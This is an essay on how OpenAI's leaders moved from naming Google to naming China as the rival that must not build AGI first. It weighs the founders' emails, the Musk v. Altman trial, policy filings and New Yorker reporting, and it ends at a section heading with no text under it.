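# OpenAI's turn to democratic-versus-authoritarian rhetoric in 2024–2025

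## OpenAI, its two named rivals and the question

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its leaders have named two different rivals that should not build AGI first. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk in an email that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). On 13 March 2025, Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, urged the White House to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI". The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the People's Republic of China (PRC).

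Altman had already raised the second theme in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, where he described a contest between "democratic AI" and "authoritarian AI", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024). Democratic AI is his phrase for AI that the United States and its allies build on principles OpenAI calls democratic, though the exact meaning varies from one OpenAI document to the next. Authoritarian AI is AI that governments such as China's and Russia's build or control. Altman was still using both terms two years later, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026).

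Below, "named rival" means the company or state that OpenAI says must not get ahead. The named rival was Google in 2015 and China in the 2025 filing. Did China replace Google as the named rival, and if so, in what sense?

### People, companies and dates

Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. When he wrote to Musk, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave OpenAI much of its early money and left in February 2018. Shortly before, he told colleagues they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He later started a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI for adding a for-profit arm.

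Greg Brockman, another co-founder, is OpenAI's president. His private journal became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever was the researcher the founders most wanted to hire away from Google. In September 2025 testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Musk called him "the most crucial recruit" and said the hiring ended his own friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page.

At Google, OpenAI's founders chiefly feared DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for roughly $500 million, as Goldman recounts in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). DeepMind's AlphaGo program later beat the world champion at Go. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) traces OpenAI's founding in large part to a wish to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory, now called Google DeepMind. The Verge's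 *Does Google even want to win at AI?* covers the reorganisation that made him its chairman.

DeepSeek is the Chinese company behind R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers). R1 came out in January 2025 and rivalled the leading American models. Lehane's filing described DeepSeek as "state-controlled", a factual claim that needs its own evidence. OpenAI also has American competitors. When it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, Fortune (2026) named Google and Anthropic, the American maker of the chatbot Claude, as its fierce competitors.

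In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended his suit, at least in the trial court, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. In October 2026 Altman gave Politico a long interview, which Huxiu condensed for Chinese readers in *Sam Altman专访* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes to Musk a "Manhattan Project for AI" outside Google | *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* |
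| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding | *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* |
| 21 July 2017 | Musk sends Brockman and Sutskever a news story on China's AI plans | *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* |
| February 2018 | Musk leaves OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Goldman |
| 25 July 2024 | Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI appears | Ma |
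| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 unsettles markets | The Next Web |
| 13 March 2025 | OpenAI sends the White House its proposals for an AI Action Plan | Lehane |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman declares a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 | Goldman |
| 18 May 2026 | A jury rejects Musk's claims against OpenAI | Goldman |
| June 2026 | OpenAI files confidentially for a stock-market listing | Fortune |
| October 2026 | Altman wants the US ahead but rejects zero-sum thinking on China | Huxiu |

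### Why it matters who the rival is

In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, according to Huxiu. In his email to Musk three months later, he gave a reason to build it despite that danger. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be better if Google were not first.

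The argument is that AI is dangerous, nobody can prevent it, somebody will therefore build it, and the wrong party will do so unless a better one gets there sooner. The rival appears only in the last step, but the case for building AI depends on that step, because the others are just as good a reason to stay out and lobby for safety rules. The argument has the same structure when the rival is the Chinese government instead of Google. Altman's op-ed used this structure and added the claim that "there is no third option". It also has the same weak points. The new entrant has to be better than the party it fears, and its entry must not speed everyone up so much that the danger grows anyway.

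The rival a company names also determines what it can ask of a government. Google is an American firm under American law, so officials who fear Google have little reason to favour OpenAI. In 2015 the founders responded to Google with donations and higher salaries, and Altman assured Musk that the new laboratory would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

Lehane's filing used competition with the PRC to argue for federal preemption (a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject), for freedom to train models on copyrighted works, and for export controls, which limit the countries that may buy advanced chips and related technology. In its public announcement of the proposals, OpenAI (2025) said its regulatory plan "neutralizes potential PRC benefit" from burdensome state laws. This request falls far short of aggressive support for all regulation, and the rivalry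 with the PRC connects it to national security.

GZERO Media reported that Google filed in the same round and also wanted weaker copyright rules. Any exemption that OpenAI won by pointing to China would have helped Google too, so in that round the two companies were closer to allies than rivals. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to leave Google out of its filing, whatever Altman privately thought of Google.

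The companies may sincerely fear China even though their warnings serve their commercial interests. The Next Web observed that Altman's plan to export American AI to friendly states also fairly describes OpenAI's market, and made a similar point about Anthropic, which would benefit from the scarce chips and small number of leading laboratories it favors. These interests make the companies' statements weaker evidence of what they believe, because they would have had a motive to make them whether or not they believed them.

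### What "displacement" could mean

On the strictest reading, China replaced Google as the party that OpenAI's leaders believed must not win, in private as well as in public. If so, internal messages and sworn testimony from after mid-2024 should name China and either omit Google or treat it as an ordinary competitor. A staff memo from the same period that warned of AGI in Google's hands would be strong evidence against this reading.

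In late 2025 Altman warned employees to expect "rough vibes" from Google's resurgence, and on 1 December he declared a code red. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that during a code red staff drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. Altman also publicly called Google "still a huge threat" that month, according to PC Gamer. But the reported parts of the code-red memo concern improvements to ChatGPT, and a company can fear losing customers to Google without thinking that Google would misuse AGI. OpenAI's response to DeepSeek is ambiguous too. Altman admitted that the company also went to code red over DeepSeek in early 2025, Windows Central reported, yet its filing to the White House treated DeepSeek as an instrument of the Chinese state. Evidence for or against replacement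 has to concern who should control AGI, which sales figures cannot settle.

A weaker claim is that China joined Google on OpenAI's list of rivals without replacing it. The best evidence would be a speech, memo or filing in which OpenAI names both to the same audience and gives the same kind of reason for fearing each. China may have joined the list before 2024. In July 2017, seven years before the op-ed, Musk passed on the news story about China's plans and remarked that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman replied "100% agreed", so at least two of the founders were already worried about China.

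Another possibility is that OpenAI always talked about Google to its staff and backers and about China to officials, and that the apparent turn of 2024 reflects how much more often it was addressing officials. If so, it should have named different rivals to different audiences within the same few weeks, and the same rival to each audience over the years. Two documents from autumn 2025 fit the first prediction, though they are a small sample. On 27 October OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office about "maintaining the country's lead in AI", and five weeks later Altman's message to employees was about Google. A warning to officials about Google, or a memo telling staff that they were racing Beijing, would count against this explanation.

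The two quotations from 2015 and 2025 are not enough to show which reading is right, because they differ in both date and audience, and either difference could explain the contrast. A fair comparison would hold one of these fixed, by comparing old private messages with recent ones, or a staff memo with a government filing from the same few months. Both readings might also be partly right, if OpenAI now names China instead of Google as its rival in Washington but names both elsewhere.

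OpenAI's founding worry may now be about Anthropic rather than Google or China. In 2015 Altman objected to AI "concentrated in the hands of the few". He made much the same objection in the October 2026 interview, when he called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out the benefits, an arrangement he attributed to Anthropic.

### What each kind of source can prove

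Private messages come closest to showing what people thought, but they reach the public through interested parties. The founders' emails became public through Musk's lawsuit and blog posts that OpenAI published in its own defence. Swift (2026) reported in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* that newly unsealed court documents included passages from Brockman's journal. OpenAI promptly accused Musk of cherry-picking.

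Both Musk's lawyers and OpenAI quoted the record selectively. The lawyers quoted him from a September 2017 call as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the longer notes that OpenAI published, the same sentence continues "and is B-corp or C-corp or something", which are forms of for-profit company. But OpenAI's own excerpt from the journal contains an ellipsis, and other material is redacted, including a passage after Brockman's answer to Musk about China. Such a record can prove that someone raised a subject, but the scarcity of references to China in the published emails is weak evidence that the founders rarely discussed it.

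Private emails are also written for an audience. Altman's May 2015 email was a pitch to Musk, a possible backer, whom Axios describes as obsessed with the idea of Hassabis and Google dominating AI. Mentioning Google was a sensible way to get his attention.

Messages to staff usually leak in fragments, and Fortune got the phrases from Altman's code-red memo through another news site, The Information. Such messages are still useful evidence of a company's priorities because they can include orders. Altman's memo delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, among other projects, to free people for ChatGPT, and it is reasonable to give a stated priority more weight when a company gives something up for it.

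Testifying under oath discourages witnesses from making things up. But they answer only what lawyers ask, often about events years in the past, and Musk was running a competitor when he testified. The verdict provides no evidence on the question of rivals. According to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, jurors heard 11 days of testimony and argument and took less than two hours to find that the claims were filed too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. PBS reported that the judge then dismissed the case and Musk promised to appeal.

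Op-eds and interviews show what account Altman was willing to give under his own name to readers who included customers, legislators and foreign governments. The 2024 op-ed is available in his exact words. Huxiu's version of the 2026 interview is an abridged translation, so it is useful for the gist of his answers but unreliable for their exact wording.

A policy filing is reliable evidence of what a company wants from officials and the arguments it expects to persuade them. Lehane's filing opens with a quotation from President Trump, cites Vice President Vance in its first paragraph and presents its requests as "freedom-focused". It shows what OpenAI wanted the administration to believe about China, but it is harder to tell from it whether OpenAI's executives believed the same, since asking for an exemption costs a company far less than delaying its advertising business.

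## Google and China in OpenAI's private record, 2015–2018

In May 2015, Altman told Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. He did not say why, and Musk replied two hours later, without asking, that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". The founders gave their reasons piecemeal over the next two and a half years, in messages collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Those reasons had more to do with the danger of anyone owning AGI alone than with Google itself.

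### The fear of a single owner

A month after his first email, Altman sent Musk a plan for a new laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed and probably safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology. Although the plan was meant to avoid concentrating power, it left five men to decide what to do when it was unclear what the good of the world required: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

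The founders softened this for the public. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk he wanted them to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He added that this was also the best way to build a leading research institution. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

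On 8 December Musk and Altman traded drafts of the opening paragraphs. Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI as widely as possible so that its power was "not overly concentrated". Altman's version included the line about "the hands of the few" that he was still echoing in 2026. Neither draft mentions Google. Musk reminded Altman that the announcement was meant to attract top talent. Much of that talent worked at Google.

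On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that Google's DeepMind was about to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people were cornering his recruits at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, and that OpenAI asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

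Musk's emails of February 2016 are better evidence of concern about who should control AGI than the fight over staff, which is ordinary business. On the 19th he guessed that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later, when Brockman asked how much to pay new researchers, Musk replied that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was objecting to what DeepMind would do with AGI, not merely to its being ahead. Musk gave no evidence that Hassabis or anyone else at DeepMind held such a philosophy, and Brockman did not ask for any, replying "Read you loud and clear".

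That April a New York Times reporter asked for Musk's response to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called fears about AI hysterical. Musk told an aide that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI.

### How a counterweight was meant to work

Altman's premise was that AI was coming anyway. These messages add a reason for not leaving it to Google: whoever owned AGI would have more power than others could check, and no company or person should have that much. By this reasoning, Google was the most likely owner, so somebody had to build a second laboratory strong enough to balance it.

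In March 2016, a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether putting AI in many hands was humanity's best protection. He replied that if many agents had "about the same capabilities", they could "keep any one bad actor in check". He admitted that OpenAI did not have all the answers.

This kind of balance needs rough equality, but Altman planned to build the *first* general AI. If OpenAI succeeded, it would become the owner that nobody could check, unless it gave the technology away. Giving things away was a large part of OpenAI's public appeal.

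In private, the founders were already qualifying their commitment to openness. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever largely agreed. He wrote that in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves too fast for anyone to respond, openness would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe system. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the moment, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

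Three weeks after the launch, Musk and Sutskever had agreed that OpenAI would stop sharing its science once its power became dangerous. After that, only the non-profit structure and the character of the people in charge would restrain it. The founders began to argue about both in 2017.

### The argument turns on Musk

The founders argued because they needed money. On 12 July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000. According to OpenAI's own timeline (OpenAI, 2024), both sides agreed on a for-profit company that summer, and in the autumn Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

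Musk's emails support part of this. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He said the control was meant to get the company started, and he expected the board to grow to perhaps sixteen people, which would leave him with about 25% of the influence.

Brockman and Sutskever were not persuaded. Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who advised OpenAI, had noted in August that their one non-negotiable demand was a guarantee against any single person having "absolute control of AGI". On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record.

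They told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his worry that Hassabis could create one. It was therefore a bad idea, they argued, to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when other structures would avoid the possibility.

Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. They accepted that this was his current intention and did not accuse him of planning to be a dictator. But he had insisted on being chief executive while saying he hated the job, and they took this as a sign that he would find it hard to give up control. Musk had also argued that their freedom to resign was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because once the company was really on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual who might leave.

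Brockman and Sutskever's argument applies to anyone who might end up in sole control of AGI, so replacing Hassabis with a better person, or Google with a charity, would not resolve their concern. The argument would also apply to the Chinese government, so someone who held this view in 2017 could name China in 2025 without changing any principle. It would apply to OpenAI under Altman too. Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and wondered whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* singled out these doubts as the most striking thing in the release.

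The two men had shares at stake in this negotiation, which is a reason for caution about their high-minded language. But they also admitted that the prospect of a payout in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier, which they probably would have left out if they had only wanted to look principled.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. The next morning, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. OpenAI created a for-profit company anyway in March 2019, a year after Musk left.

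### Musk's verdict, January 2018

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a chart counting the papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy warned that the measure was imperfect because not every company cares about publishing.

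Musk forwarded it to the OpenAI leadership within the hour and said they were certain to fail relative to Google. He wrote that everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance" without "immediate and dramatic action". He saw two ways to avoid this: a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work.

Karpathy noted that night that DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and that its parent Alphabet had earned about $20 billion. OpenAI could not raise money on that scale. He also thought that a laboratory too small to compete might do harm by publishing, because Google could copy its advances and apply them at scale, and OpenAI would then be helping Google "for free". This objection is more damaging than Musk's, which was that OpenAI was too weak to counterbalance Google.

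He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose self-driving cars might one day pay for the research. Musk agreed that Tesla was the only path with any hope, but wrote that even then "the probability of being a counterweight to Google is small". Brockman and Sutskever, who had refused four months earlier to let Musk control a new company, would have had to accept one he already ran. Musk left the board in February. By December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at 0% without a dramatic change.

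OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google, but it had been running on Google's machines. Nine days before that last email, Altman had mentioned to Musk that he was working on a deal to move its computing to Microsoft.

### China in July 2017

China entered this correspondence while Google was still the main worry. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. On 21 July, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever the New York Times report, *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030*. He wrote that "they" would do whatever it took to get hold of OpenAI's work, then added, "Maybe another reason to change course."

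Brockman agreed and set out the path he and Sutskever had in mind. OpenAI would be a non-profit doing AI research until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company doing research and making hardware from 2018. The last step was a "Government project", with "when: ??" beside it. The next passage is redacted. Musk replied that they should talk that weekend, because he had "a tentative game plan".

Musk feared that Google might build AGI first, but in this email he expected China to take what OpenAI had built, which assumes that OpenAI would have something worth taking. OpenAI could compete with Google by hiring people and buying chips, but protecting its work from a determined foreign state would require guards and secrecy, which a government is better at providing. That may be why the third and last step in Brockman's path involved a government, although he did not explain the step. He did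 not say which government he meant, or whether it would pay for the project, protect it or own it.

The founders already wanted to change OpenAI's structure to get money and hardware before the news from Beijing. Eight days earlier, Brockman had texted Zilis that a non-profit was the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now", a view he shared with Sutskever and Musk. Musk was therefore right to call China *another* reason for the change.

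Altman was not among the recipients, so the exchange is evidence only about Musk and Brockman. OpenAI had reason to publish it because the middle step, a for-profit company, helped its case that Musk had known about and supported one. Keegan, covering OpenAI's December 2024 release for Sherwood News, described the same purpose. Musk's lawyers wanted documents about promises to a charity, so neither side was choosing documents for what they revealed about China.

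Some of the founders' thinking never went into email. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but preferred "not to put either of those in email". A request for government money would have counted as fundraising. OpenAI also blacked out a rival's name in Musk's email of 26 December 2018, where he wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of" that rival. Musk had just compared OpenAI with DeepMind and Google, so the name is probably Hassabis or someone else at Google, but this is a guess.

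### What Altman told intelligence officials

The evidence of Altman's own use of China in this period comes from journalism. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of him by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the summary in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman met US intelligence officials in 2017 and told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When they asked for evidence, he replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never delivered it. Officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a programme, and one of them told the magazine, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

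In May 2015, Altman wanted Y Combinator to start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and saw Google as the competitor it had to beat. Two years later he used the same comparison for China, saying it had a Manhattan Project of its own and that OpenAI had to catch up.

The official called Altman's claim a sales pitch, which could mean that Altman invented it, exaggerated, or repeated a rumour he half believed. Landymore went further in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, writing that the official concluded Altman "had made it all up". China did publish a national AI plan in 2017, but a published industrial strategy is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI. Kanchwala and Landymore date the first briefings only to 2017, which leaves open whether Altman had the plan in mind. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*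 (2025) argued that Beijing was pursuing long-term development and that the race to AGI was an American one. That fits what the officials found, but a description of Chinese policy in 2025 cannot settle what was happening in 2017.

The official is unnamed, and readers cannot tell which agency checked, how thoroughly it looked or whether the official had a grievance against Altman. An intelligence service can also fail to find a programme that exists. However, Farrow and Marantz spoke with more than a hundred people close to Altman, and with Altman himself many times, as they told the magazine's editor, David Remnick, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Brockman's "Government project" also shows that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about the government that same year. The reporting is therefore good evidence that Altman used China as an argument when asking officials for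 money, but weaker evidence that he knew the Chinese project was imaginary.

If the account is right, Altman was telling American officials about a race with China seven years before his op-ed, and what changed in 2024 was that he said so in public. Marantz told Remnick that Altman presented China as the enemy "in a national security context" and Google as the enemy in a corporate one. Kanchwala likewise reported that Altman stressed national competition when talking to officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination when talking to people worried about safety. The audience explanation predicts this pattern. The July 2017 exchange fits it less well, since Musk raised China with two colleagues rather than with officials.

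### The "countries plan"

Farrow and Marantz also reported a 2017 scheme that OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, had presented ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body for cooperation on AI safety. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, Brockman instead suggested that OpenAI could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war.

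Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Under the plan, every government might prefer that nobody paid, but none could risk being the one left out, so all would pay and none would gain a lead.

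Hedley understood the reasoning to be that the approach had worked for nuclear weapons and so could work for AI. He told the magazine that nobody disputed the premise, which he put as "what if we sold it to Putin?", even though they might be discussing the most destructive technology ever invented. A junior researcher remembered thinking in the meeting that the idea was insane. According to Landymore, executives dropped the plan some months later, after employees threatened to quit.

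OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and told the magazine that nobody had taken such a plan seriously. At most, it said, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks to encourage cooperation between nations. According to PC Gamer, The New Yorker replied that it had reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was popular with executives. Marantz told Remnick that another defence was that OpenAI had talked about *giving* the technology to these countries, not selling it.

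The evidence here is better than for the briefings. Hedley and Clark spoke under their own names, and the reporters had documents to check their memories against. However, Clark now leads policy at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and Hedley is a former employee who lost the argument at the time. OpenAI disputes how serious the talks were and what they were for, but its statement accepts that some took place.

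Even OpenAI's version is hard to reconcile with the idea that China was already its named rival. Leaders who believed that a government must not get AGI would not have discussed selling or giving it to that government. In a single year, China appeared as a likely thief in Musk's email, a competitor in Altman's briefings and a possible customer or partner in the countries plan. Its role depended on what OpenAI's leaders wanted at the time, and in two of the three cases they wanted money from governments. By contrast, the founders consistently treated Google as the party to beat.

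### "Better red than dead"

Brockman, who was behind the countries plan according to the New Yorker, also wrote the plainest rejection of racing in the founders' correspondence. In his long reply to Musk's verdict of 31 January 2018, which also appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He said OpenAI therefore had to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, because it was trying to build safe AGI and was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

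People in the West who used the Cold War slogan "better red than dead" meant that living under Communist rule, however bad, was better than dying in a nuclear war. Committed anti-Communists reversed it to "better dead than red". In Brockman's version, losing to a rival would be bad, but a race that ended in an AI nobody could control would be worse.

He probably meant any rival by "red", since he was answering an email about Google and the visible part of his reply does not mention China. Taken literally, the word points to China, and the phrase would mean he was willing to see Beijing win.

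Brockman's ranking limits the counterweight argument. The goal of reaching AGI before Google is a reason to hurry as the race gets closer, but under his ranking, a close enough race is a reason to stop and let the other side win. OpenAI later made a related promise in its public Charter of April 2018, saying it would assist a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first.

The evidence on how far Brockman meant this is mixed. He put the passage under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and wrote that OpenAI needed to *communicate* the outlook, so it was partly advice about reputation. The same email proposed custom AI hardware, a "massive AI data center" and growth from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, plans that are hard to reconcile with a willingness to lose. Brockman was also trying to keep Musk, who had just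 threatened to cut his involvement to near zero. But Musk was complaining that OpenAI was too slow, so Brockman probably would not have offered him a refusal to race unless he believed some of it.

His list also included giving governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice". He wrote that officials often mistrusted companies' recommendations, and gave an example that OpenAI later blacked out. If the New Yorker's sources are right, Altman had spent part of the previous year telling intelligence officials about a Chinese project for which he had no evidence.

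### The founding as told in court

In spring 2026, both sides of *Musk v. Altman* had to explain to a jury in Oakland why OpenAI existed. Musk traced it to a 2015 conversation with Google's Larry Page. Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, Musk worried about the risks, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who puts people ahead of future digital beings. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

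Musk told the court that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent in AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and his answer was "an open-source nonprofit" (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

Musk's emails support the claim that he feared Google, but not that he was devoted to a particular structure. In November 2015 he told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary American company. Six weeks later he replied "Yup" to Sutskever's view that OpenAI did not need to share its science. The evidence for the quarrel with Page is Musk's own recollection of a private talk eleven years earlier, given in a lawsuit where he stood to gain a great deal if OpenAI had been founded for a charitable purpose.

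Musk used Google to explain why OpenAI had to be a charity. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* reports that OpenAI's lead counsel, William Savitt, told jurors a charity was not enough. He said the for-profit company of 2019 was critical to buying computing power and paying top scientists, so that OpenAI could stay competitive with Google's DeepMind. The dispute was about a donor's rights, so neither man had much reason to bring up China.

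Altman testified that Google had seemed so far ahead that he almost did not start OpenAI, according to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But he emphasized Musk more. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that the founders believed AGI should not be "under the control of any one person, no matter how good their intents". Musk had wanted total control at first and had promised to reduce it over time, but Altman did not believe him because, in his experience, the founders of successful companies rarely give up power. Altman also recalled a "hair-raising moment" when the others asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died in control of it. Musk said he had not thought about it much, and that he might pass it on to his children.

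This is much closer to Brockman and Sutskever's argument of September 2017 than to Altman's email of May 2015, in which the party to avoid was a company. Altman's fellow founders had put the concern in writing nine years earlier, so he did not invent it for the trial. Still, this version of the founding was the one that most helped him as a defendant against Elon Musk.

Brockman's private journal helped the defence less. According to Local News Matters, he wrote that he could not see OpenAI becoming a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", and that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". These passages are evidence of how the founders treated Musk and have no bearing on whether they feared Google or China more.

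During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that, like many trials, it came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) took that remark as its theme. The jury was advisory, but she adopted its finding as her own, AP reported. The finding concerned only the filing deadline, so it did not settle whom to believe about OpenAI's founding.

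## OpenAI's public case for international cooperation

In its 2018 Charter and its 2023 plan for governing superintelligence, OpenAI described the danger as a careless race among developers of any nationality and proposed cooperation as the remedy. Neither document warns of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, although Altman was telling intelligence officials in 2017 that one existed, according to the New Yorker.

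### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Brockman's "better red than dead" email. The Charter said that OpenAI would try to build AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefited everyone. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

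When two laboratories are nearly tied, each has a reason to skip safety tests, because a delay could let the other win. If one stops competing and helps the leader, the leader can take time to run them. This works only if the leader believes the other laboratory's promise to stop and help, which is a reason to make that promise in public.

The Charter names no country or company, so under its wording a careful laboratory in Beijing could have qualified for OpenAI's help, as could DeepMind. But OpenAI did not define "value-aligned", and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It could have rejected any laboratory whose values it disliked, and could easily have justified rejecting one that answered to the Chinese Communist Party. It did not explain how an American company could assist a foreign project if the US government objected. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at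 the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI was therefore promising to compete for years and then stop when it had the most to lose by stopping.

OpenAI was still citing the promise in early 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. In the same essay, OpenAI called for a global conversation about how to govern AI and how to share its benefits and access to it.

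The promise outlasted Altman's 2024 op-ed by almost two years. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's new principles had dropped it. That month Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology broadly so that "no one" has the ring. He still shared the founders' fear of a single owner, but OpenAI no longer offered to give way to anyone. From July 2024 until it dropped the promise, OpenAI had a commitment that could in principle have helped a Chinese project, even though its chief executive had publicly ruled out any option other than democratic or authoritarian AI.

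### An atomic energy agency for AI

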